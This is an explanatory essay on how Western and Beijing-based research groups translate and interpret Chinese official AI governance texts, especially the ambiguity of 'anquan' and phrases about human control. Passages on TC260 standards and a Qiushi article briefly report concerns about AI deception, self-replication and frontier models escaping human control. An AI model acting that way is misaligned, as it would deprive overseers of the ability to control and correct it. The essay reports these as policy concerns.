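# How Outside Researchers Translate and Interpret China's Official AI Governance Messages

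## The official texts and the groups that translate them

China's Communist Party and government publish a great deal about artificial intelligence, including development plans, laws, regulations, technical standards, leaders' speeches and newspaper commentaries. Nearly all of it appears in Chinese first, and much of it never gets an official English version. English-language readers, including many who make policy towards China, rely instead on a small number of research groups and newsletters that select documents, translate or summarise them, and interpret them.

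Since about 2023, a growing share of the official texts has been about AI safety. The groups that translate them disagree about why. Some see real worry about the technology, others see a political and diplomatic tool, and many see both. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) also complicates translation because it means both "safety" and "security".

### Who issues what

Several institutions speak for the Chinese state, with differing authority. The Party leadership sets direction, the State Council (China's cabinet) turns it into plans, and the legislature and ministries write rules that legally bind companies. The table runs roughly from the top of this hierarchy to the bottom. The order is approximate because a Party decision outranks a statute politically, but a court can enforce only the statute.

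| Type of text | Issuer | Main audience | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decisions, leaders' speeches | Central Committee, Politburo, Xi Jinping | Officials at every level | Third Plenum decision, 2024 |
| Government plans | State Council | Ministries, local governments | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Agencies, courts, companies | AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law |
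| Regulations | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), often with other ministries | Companies offering AI services | Generative AI rules, 2023 |
| Technical standards | Standards committees, above all TC260 | Engineers, compliance staff | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Diplomatic initiatives | Foreign Ministry, leaders abroad | Foreign governments | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 |
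| Party journals | *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Party members and officials | Leaders' speeches and essays explaining policy |
| State media | *People's Daily*, Xinhua | The public, at home and abroad | Commentaries and news reports |

A plenum is a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, held once or twice a year, that sets strategy for the whole government. For this reason, Kwan Yee Ng counted plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of the leadership's thinking in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The official study materials, co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, gave more detail. They list AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of public safety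 and national security, and the editors tell officials to look ahead and keep risks as small as possible. None of this binds companies until ministries write it into rules, and Ng left open how they would do so.

AI legislation has moved slowly. The government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, and two groups of scholars soon wrote drafts, one of them under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Both drafts included provisions on the most capable models. Neither was an official text, though a translated draft law is easy to mistake for one. A senior official of the National People's Congress suggested that he preferred to apply existing rules flexibly and try policies locally first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found no rush to pass an AI law in later legislative plans, and the organisation's newsletter was still covering scholars' drafts in October 2026.

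The binding rules on AI therefore come mostly from the CAC. Ng described three sets, covering recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes), and generative AI services. Developers must enter their systems in an algorithm registry and complete a safety self-assessment when they register. Regulators had mainly been interested in social stability and data security, but Ng argued that they could use the same tools for other purposes, such as requiring developers to check whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

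What goes into a self-assessment depends on the technical standards, and a single translated document can give a misleading picture of them. In February 2024 TC260, an official standards committee, issued a technical document that sorted risks into five main categories. It also advised AI providers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with chemical or biological weapons, but set no concrete tests for them. In May the first draft of a national standard based on that document left out the long-term risks. In September the same committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses frontier risks at length, including AI that escapes human control. Readers who saw only the May draft would have formed the opposite impression of the committee's interest in these risks from readers who saw only the September framework. The final versions of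 China's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms.

Other official texts are meant for foreign readers. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened, China put forward a global action plan on AI governance and proposed a new international cooperation organisation, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Official accounts of leaders' meetings are also meant for foreign readers, and they are one-sided by design. After Xi met Donald Trump in autumn 2025, the Chinese side publicised Xi's remark that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI.

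Warnings for ordinary users are at the other end. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, warning that it could spread misinformation. The title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The manual's authority is hard to rank because it came from a security ministry but has a joke title. Reports from state-affiliated think tanks are even harder to rank, since officials may read them closely without endorsing them.

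### The groups

Systematic translation of Chinese AI policy more or less began with DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University. It started in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank. One of its first major translations was the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council had issued that July and which aimed for a "world-leading level" in AI by 2030. Foreign governments and markets had noticed the ambition, and a full English text let them check the details. DigiChina became a joint project with Stanford in June 2019. The Ford Foundation is its major funder, and an AI ethics initiative of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab funded it earlier. DigiChina publishes full translations and analysis.

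DigiChina also shows how small this field is. Its first special report, in October 2019, included work by 14 specialists. Helen Toner, a senior figure at the Georgetown centre described next, co-wrote one article. Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote another, and a third featured an interview with Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI. By 2026 DigiChina had slowed down. In June, the newest dated item on its front page was from 16 December 2025.

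The other large source of full translations is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much work on AI risk, and it was still publishing in 2026. CSET (2026) describes its task as giving decision-makers analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies, and its *Reports* page lists translations among its regular products. These are usually complete documents with little commentary, which makes them useful to people who want to argue about the wording. They include the TC260 document of February 2024, which CSET titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in English.

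Concordia AI calls itself a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It has a second office in Singapore and has described itself as independent of government funding. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carries summaries and short readings more often than full translations. It is probably the most regular English source on the subject, with four numbered briefs published between 10 September and 29 October 2026. One covered version 3.0 of the TC260 framework within weeks of its release. Ng's talk also gave an English-speaking audience the substance of the Third Plenum study materials.

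Concordia also takes part in the Chinese safety debate that it reports on. It runs a platform that tests frontier models for risk, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July at the World AI Conference, where it also hosted a forum with speakers including Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan.

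That is one reason the label "Western", often applied to this whole group of interpreters, fits Concordia badly. Concordia explains China to foreigners from inside Chinese institutions, while keeping ties to foreign ones. According to GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*, Concordia's founder and chief executive advises the World AI Conference, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and serves as an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Tse is also a policy affiliate of GovAI, a British research institute, and formerly advised the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit.

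Concordia AI's best-known product is the report series *State of AI Safety in China*, which covers policy, diplomacy, expert opinion, company practice and technical research. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had reported nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups. The growth looks large, but the figures are not fully comparable because the 2024 number is a six-month average and the later ones are for single months. A count of papers also doesn't measure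 funding, jobs or influence on policy.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank funded by its endowment and outside donors, mostly interprets China's official texts rather than translating them. Its China AI Initiative works from Chinese-language sources, data and fieldwork. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) introduced English readers to version 2.0 of the TC260 framework and argued that it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also examined the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Scott Singer, who co-directs the initiative, also convenes unofficial talks between experts, known as Track 2 dialogues, according to his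 biography in Singer and Munga (2026).

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin covers AI as one subject among many in its briefings. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set it up in 2013. MERICS has influenced technology policy since 2016, when its study of *Made in China 2025*, the State Council's industrial plan, did much to make the plan famous in Europe.

The newsletters are smaller and freer. Ding, who teaches political science at George Washington University, describes ChinAI as "(sometimes) weekly" translations. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding asks readers to pay what they like, and everyone gets the same content. Readers also help choose what ChinAI translates. A vote led to the 2026 issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which translated part of a safety report by CAICT, a state-affiliated research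 academy. ChinaTalk, an American outlet that relies partly on subscribers, spends more time on what Chinese engineers and founders write for each other. In September 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translated a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek. Liu broke off a thought about communism with the words "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". Unofficial Chinese sources are generally more candid than a State Council plan, but they are also shaped by censorship.

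### Money, location and access

A group's funding and purpose affect which documents it translates. CSET exists to advise on security, so it has an obvious reason to translate texts about military technology. Concordia exists to work on safety, and its readers regularly see safety passages taken from documents that are mostly about growth. Someone who read only those passages could easily overestimate how much of China's AI policy concerns catastrophic risks.

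Concordia also reports material that is less flattering to the Chinese authorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged loss-of-control risks from very advanced AI but ranked them a medium-to-low priority because it thought them unlikely in the near term. The same issue pointed out that China's arms control white paper mentioned AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other weapons and cyber risks. Readers should allow for the fact that an organisation in Beijing has reasons to stay on good terms with the authorities, but a publicist would have left these details out.

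A group's location also affects who can fund it. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit can conduct or finance activities in the country only if it registers an office or files temporary activities through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the money. EconoTimes cites an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that such rules, along with limited philanthropy, favour work inside established institutions. If so, the Chinese safety research that outsiders read about comes mainly from universities and state-backed laboratories, partly because few others can afford it.

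China has treated MERICS more harshly than the other groups. On 22 March 2021 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced sanctions on ten European individuals and four institutions, including MERICS, in retaliation for EU sanctions over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The measures barred the individuals from entering China and restricted the institutions from doing business there. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations and said it would continue its work. SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021) protested that China had hit institutions central to European research on the country. One of nearly 1,000 academics who signed a separate statement told VOA (2021) that the sanctions were an attempt to silence scholars outside China. In April 2025 China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament, but not those on MERICS.

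An institute under sanctions has less access to China, so it has to rely more on documents. Carnegie's researchers, by contrast, can do fieldwork, and three contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) travelled to the Shanghai conference and wrote about what they saw.

Documents have become harder to get as well. In spring 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to several collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. At about the same time, Wind, a financial data company, restricted overseas users' access to some of its company information. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese data, including CSET's, had helped provoke the restrictions. Laws, CAC rules and standards mostly stayed public, since companies need to read them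 to comply. Outsiders lost some of the surrounding evidence that helps show whether anyone acts on an official text after it is published.

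## How translation choices change the message

At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in 2018, China's leaders called for AI that was *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), which DigiChina translated as "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xi repeated the same phrase at the second session, in April 2025, but Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI translated it as "safe, reliable, and controllable". Anyone comparing the two English versions could reasonably conclude that the leadership's concern had shifted from hackers and foreign interference to what AI systems might do on their own.

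DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, which carried Wagner and Zhou's comments, includes a note by editor-in-chief Graham Webster saying that the English translation of *anquan* is "rarely perfect, and varies by context".

The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety", which usually suggests accidents, or "security", which suggests enemies. Some translators avoid choosing by writing both. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, used "safety/security" where the context was ambiguous and a single word where he thought the context made the meaning clear. He did this because *anquan* in Chinese AI policy can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models, or keeping politically sensitive material out of their output.

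The double form "safe/secure" is honest but clumsy. Readers can't tell from it whether the Chinese author meant both things or the translator couldn't decide. A translator who uses it may still have an opinion about the meaning. Sheehan translated the leaders' phrase as "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but argued that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI rather than to the technical safety of the systems.

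Translators' habits have also changed. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper used "security issues" in a passage that mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most translators would probably write "safety" there now. In 2025, Ding put "Safety/Security" in the title of a translated report.

Chinese usage may also have changed. Sheehan told Colville in an interview, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), that when the Party talked about AI *anquan* in the past, it mostly meant ideological security, political stability and content control. Over the previous year, he had begun to see officials use the term in ways closer to the Western idea of catastrophic risk. If he is right, a translator who always uses the same English word will misrepresent either the older texts or the newer ones.

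### The Third Plenum clause

The Third Plenum decision addresses AI safety in a single clause. The Party's official English version translates it as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." Sheehan translated it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

The official version is softer, since "oversight" could mean little more than monitoring the industry, while "regulation" suggests rules companies must obey. Sheehan's version also uses the compound noun "AI safety", the English name of a research field concerned largely with catastrophic risks. A reader of his wording alone might expect a dedicated regulator to follow, although Sheehan said the form of the oversight was unclear.

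Both versions use "safety", and Sheehan defended that choice by pointing to where the clause appears in the document. The clause falls in a large section on national security risks, under a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers disaster prevention and relief. Earlier items in the list include food and drug safety and monitoring for biological threats. Sheehan concluded that the drafters were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean chatbot content, because the decision deals with that in a separate section.

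His point about content is the strongest because it rules out the meaning *anquan* had most often carried in earlier AI rules. The rest of his argument is less conclusive, since the neighbouring items suggest how much harm the drafters had in mind but not what would cause it. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would fit the list just as well as a model that escaped its developers' control. The AI clause also comes right after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, which could support translating the word as "security".

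Official commentary on the decision didn't settle the question. An explainer published with it mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. A later commentary in the *People's Daily* came closer, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

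But those English phrases are Sheehan's own translations, and in each he chose "safety" over "security". "Frontier security technology" would sound more like a defence against hackers. Both translations keep the reference to general-purpose large models, so the commentary is still evidence that its writer was thinking about the most capable systems. Sheehan called the overall picture mixed. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) later urged more caution about such readings, using a bilingual safety pledge by Chinese companies as its main example.

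### "Human control"

The phrase "human control" looks easier to translate, and its English wording has hardly changed since 2021. In September of that year, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan saw this as the first hint that concern about frontier AI had reached policy discussions. But the norms were soft law from one ministry and didn't necessarily represent the leadership's views.

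Xi gave the phrase much more authority in October 2023, when he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a brief statement of how China thinks countries should govern AI together. One of its principles was that AI should always remain "under human control".

China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, used more vivid language that year when he told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate, so its quotations are useful but not a balanced sample.

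In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) described this as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks. It was much narrower than the 2023 principle because it covered who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, not whether people can control AI systems in general.

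In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as MIRI quotes him in English. According to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, this was his first known mention of loss of control (失控, *shikong*) as a risk specific to AI. In January, he had used the idea about future technologies in general.

Arcesati thought the change of wording mattered because the older term, "controllable" (可控, *kekong*), can refer in Chinese AI policy to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The newer term, "loss of control", more likely refers to AI systems misbehaving. But she wasn't sure that China's leaders shared the international safety community's worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people want.

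Some English translations of China's preference for domestic technology are easy to misread. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for AI software and hardware that were *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which CSET translated as "autonomously controllable" and Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* as "self-controlled". To readers familiar with AI risk, both sound like descriptions of machines that govern themselves. Webster explained in another note that *zizhu* here clearly means independence from problematic foreign suppliers or interference, and that DigiChina usually translates it as "independent" or "indigenous". The phrase therefore has little to do with human control of machines.

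During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, even the official English versions of his message about human control of AI differed. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quoted his public remarks at the White House that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) quoted the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the private talks: "AI must be kept under human control." Xinhua reported from the same talks that "the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies", in an article carried by Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate* (2026).

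In its sentence, the ministry doesn't specify who should do the controlling, while Xinhua gives the job to China and the United States. Under either wording, Xi could have meant an engineer's ability to shut down a model, a government's power over the companies that build it, or the Party's authority over both. Channing Lee quoted the ministry's sentence in a newsletter for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, about why China's safety debate differs from America's. Many American readers associate the phrase with a machine that disobeys its makers, but in a one-party state it can also mean that no technology should escape the Party's supervision.

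The American side also added to the confusion. Lee reported in SCSP (2026), *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after the visit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the same agreement as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". Stan explained that Trump had recently started calling AI in general "super intelligence". Someone who didn't know that could easily think the two governments had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than humans.

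### Official English and independent English

An independent translation can make a Chinese text sound less threatening than the official English wording does. TC260's draft national standard of May 2024 had the official English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but CSET changed "security" to "safety".

CSET's translation *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) uses "safety" rather than "security" in most places. CSET explains in a footnote that the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems ("safety" in English) rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage ("security").

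That distinction is sensible, but it fits parts of this standard badly. CSET writes in its introduction that the draft is mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content that the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The first item in the appendix of "main safety risks" is incitement to subvert state power. Companies must also carry out "safety assessments" of their data sources and reject any source in which more than 5% of the information is "illegal and unhealthy". Readers who only skimmed the headings might think the standard was about preventing dangerous AI. "Security" would have made the political purpose clearer, though it would have been an odd word for discrimination or copyright infringement.

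CSET also switches between "safety" and "security". Its opening summary of the standard refers to "training data safety", but the chapter on that subject is titled "Training Data Security Requirements". Inside the chapter, "Data Source Safety" is followed by "Data Content Security". According to the footnote, *anquan* occurs throughout the Chinese text, so the English suggests distinctions that the Chinese probably doesn't make. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), an overview of several such translations, describes the standards as "safety- and security-related", which is close to Sheehan's solution.

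Small differences in translation can matter in speeches too. In July 2026 Xi warned of two kinds of AI risk, *neisheng* and *yansheng* (内生和衍生风险). An English text from Fudan University in Shanghai has "intrinsic and derivative risks", while contributors to DigiChina's forum wrote "inherent and secondary". "Intrinsic" and "inherent" mean much the same, and Arcesati took the first term as a hint that Xi might be worried about flaws in the design of models. "Derivative" risks follow from something else, but "secondary" can also mean less important, so an English reader might wrongly think that Xi had ranked the two.

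The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment printed beside the English one, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English version puts safety before development, drops "research" and calls the network an association. These changes make the body sound more like the foreign safety institutes to which China compares it. An English reader might also expect a more formal organisation than the Chinese name suggests.

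Translators can reduce some of these problems by printing the Chinese next to a difficult term, as CSET often does. Its notes on the May 2024 draft also explain that the word it translates as "foreign" covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. This definition affects how companies must treat their training data, because the draft tells them to balance foreign data with domestic data.

CSET also preserves the difference between *ying* (应), "shall", and *yi* (宜), "should". Under the draft, companies "shall" filter all their training data, but "should" publish a summary of the parts that involve intellectual property. A translation that used "must" for both would make China's copyright disclosure rules look stricter than they are.

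## How analysts judge what a text reveals

Even with a perfect translation, analysts need other evidence to judge whether a sentence reflects the view of the leadership, a ministry or one writer. They identify who issued the text, compare its wording with earlier official phrases, read the commentary that follows it, trace where its ideas came from, and check their interpretation with people in China's policy community. Few analysts do all of this every time, and only those with good contacts can do the last step.

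The issuer roughly determines a text's place in the ranking, from Party decisions down to newspaper commentaries. Bylines complicate this because some articles in the Party press carry invented names. Tsai Wen-hsuan, in *中共內部的政治暗碼* ("Political codes inside the Chinese Communist Party"), explains that writing groups inside Party bodies often sign with a pun on their title. The group at the Party's Organisation Department, for example, uses the name Zhong Zuwen (仲祖文), which sounds like an abbreviation of "Central Organisation Department writing group". Chinese officials can decode such names, but a foreign reader could easily mistake Zhong for a staff journalist.

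Party writers reuse set phrases, so a change of wording is often deliberate. But a phrase's purpose can change while its wording stays the same. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan gives what he calls a cursory history of one example, the instruction to "attach equal importance to development and security" (发展和安全并重), which appears in the 2023 rules on generative AI. Around 2014, the phrase meant that officials should care more about security than they had under Xi's predecessor. By 2023, security already dominated technology policy, so the same words meant that officials should make more room for growth.

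The most developed part of the method is tracing ideas to their source, which *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) calls reverse engineering. Sheehan starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one back through the ministries, scholars, companies and journalists who shaped it.

His best example is the 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis". Chinese officials had been discussing how to control deepfakes. Tencent, a technology company with large investments in games and entertainment, disliked the word "deepfake" and published reports promoting "deep synthesis" instead. The new term spread into official discussions and became the title of the regulation. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's anger in 2017 at news apps whose algorithms chose what people read, but they also protect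 delivery workers, because academics and reporters had documented how dangerous algorithmic scheduling made the job.

Drawing a broader conclusion from cases like these, Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, that senior leaders are "the ultimate backstop": they can stop an idea they dislike, but mostly have no opinion on the details of AI regulation. An analyst who treats every clause as Xi's personal wish will therefore often be wrong.

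Reverse engineering works best on regulations, which have specific requirements and usually go through public drafts. Speeches and essays give analysts much less evidence to work from, but most of the argument about China's safety language concerns them. Reverse engineering is also better at explaining the past than predicting the future. In 2023 Sheehan thought China would likely release a comprehensive AI law in the years ahead, but more than three years later scholars were still circulating drafts.

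### Xi's message to the Politburo

Xi delivered the April 2025 message himself at a Politburo study session, so there was no doubt about who issued it. DigiChina asked eight specialists, including Helen Toner, Paul Triolo and Johanna Costigan, what was new in it, what was old and what was missing from it.

A reader can do part of that sorting by comparing the message with the 2018 session. The call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI had already appeared there. Xi's call for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response was newer, which suggests he expected some AI risks to need something like disaster planning. The message didn't mention loss of control, and Xi isn't known to have named it as an AI-specific risk until July 2026.

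Translating *anquan* as "safe" or "secure" also changes how the passage on early warning reads. It sounds like a plan for AI accidents if the translator chooses "safe", but with "secure" it could just as well be about foreign hackers.

The circumstances of the message support a different reading. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the leadership as newly confident after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model early that year. Leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster, while also promising new AI laws. Xi was therefore talking about emergency response while his government was pushing AI into as much of the economy as it could.

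Later statements make the newer part of the message look like settled policy. In July 2026 Xi again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the *People's Daily* and the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* were still repeating the formula that autumn. Such repetition is good evidence that officials should take a phrase seriously, though it doesn't show which emergencies Xi has in mind.

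### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* printed a much more dramatic warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan (青原) (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The article added that during a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*, "intelligence explosion"), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and there might even be major risks "threatening human survival".

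*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also mentions a more cautious reading, in which the article gives the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change of policy.

Sheehan's claim is plausible but needs a qualification. Nine months earlier, People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, had interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence. Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to lead human society into a danger from which it could never recover. He went further than Qing Yuan by recommending a slower pace. But these were a scientist's opinions, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts in English with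 a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. Qing Yuan's warning is not attributed to a scientist, which makes it more significant.

*Qiushi*'s print edition also named risks that a commentary on the journal's website had left out four months earlier. Published two days after Xi's speech in July, 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let AI, this fine steed, run both fast and steadily") listed algorithmic bias, information bubbles and the misuse of data as the risks of AI. It did not mention loss of control or human survival, both of which appeared in the print edition.

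The byline supports the cautious side. It lists no job or institution for Qing Yuan, which could well be the pen name of a writing group, but the name alone doesn't show which group. The rest of the issue also suggests that the editors weren't imposing a single view of AI. In the same column, Zhou Guoping (2026) argued in *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the age of AI, our mental powers are even more precious") that AI is a machine made by humans, not a new species, and that there is no clear sign it will become conscious. The two articles don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, but Zhou's reassuring essay is hard to reconcile with a campaign to alarm the Party.

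On 27 November the journal's website, 求是网, republished the first part of Qing Yuan's article, including the sentence about human survival, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). So the editors were not embarrassed by the sentence, but republication by the same journal can't show that anyone else in the Party agrees with it.

On 1 December the *People's Daily* returned to the subject with Zhang Hongshi's (2026) *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for AI development"). Zhang mentioned systems getting out of control and repeated Xi's line about human control, but left out human survival and the *zhineng baofa*. He runs a provincial academy of social sciences, so this omission proves little. His article is more useful for interpreting Xi's phrase about "intrinsic and derivative" risks. Arcesati of MERICS had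 tentatively linked "intrinsic" to flaws in the design of models. Zhang gives hallucinations, data abuse and deepfakes as examples of intrinsic and application risks, and puts the public harm from out-of-control systems under "derivative". If other officials use the words as he does, analysts can look for "derivative" to find references to loss of control.

The quoted sentence alone also doesn't show readers how Qing Yuan uses it. Qing Yuan places it at the end of a passage on cross-border dangers, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, to support the claim that no country can manage AI alone. Qing Yuan then criticises "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends starting cooperation in less sensitive areas such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The article contains no call to slow AI development and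 no specific plan for preventing human extinction.

The translation of the disputed phrase *zhineng baofa* matters because "intelligence explosion" has a technical meaning in English. It refers to AI that improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so quickly surpasses humans. jacquesthibs reported that some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst", which could just mean a period of rapid progress. The usual Chinese translation of the technical term is 智能爆炸, which uses the ordinary word for an explosion, so the choice of *baofa* (爆发) instead favours "burst". But *baofa*, which usually means an outbreak or eruption, is also the word in the Chinese name for the Cambrian explosion, so "explosion" isn't a mistranslation.

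The context slightly favours the technical meaning. Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution" and that older methods of assessment can't predict the limits of their abilities, so Qing Yuan had probably come across the idea of self-improving AI. The reference to human survival is clear under either reading, so the choice of translation matters less here.

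The evidence shows at most that the editors of a very authoritative journal thought it acceptable to warn about existential risk. That is new and important, but it isn't evidence that the Politburo has adopted the same view. The article also appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after they met. The article's message about cooperation would have suited the meeting whatever its writers believed.

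### Reactions to the pacing essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should slow the development of the most capable models. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on "distillation", in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. He thought America could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian states allowed.

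The official reaction was quick and hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". The phrase "Cold War script" came from the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, whose commentary presented the essay as a plan to contain China disguised as concern about safety. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, also spoke of "fearmongering", and some observers concluded that China had rejected all cooperation on AI safety.

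That conclusion went too far. Guo's full remark, as reported in English in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), was that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. He was clearly criticising the essay, but he didn't address whether companies should slow down.

The timing also suggests that the China provisions caused most of the anger. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had all said during the summer that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government didn't react officially until the same idea came with export controls and criticism of the Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang thought this predictable because they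 expect the Party always to respond to the attack rather than the proposal.

On 10 September, two days before the essay appeared, the *Global Times* itself reported that three researchers at the American company Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, and it contains none of the later talk of plots against China. News reports are usually calmer than commentaries, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it's hard to argue that the newspaper considered the subject itself an American trick.

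Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In conversations with them, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one possible response. But Sheehan and Zhuang also made clear that the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing".

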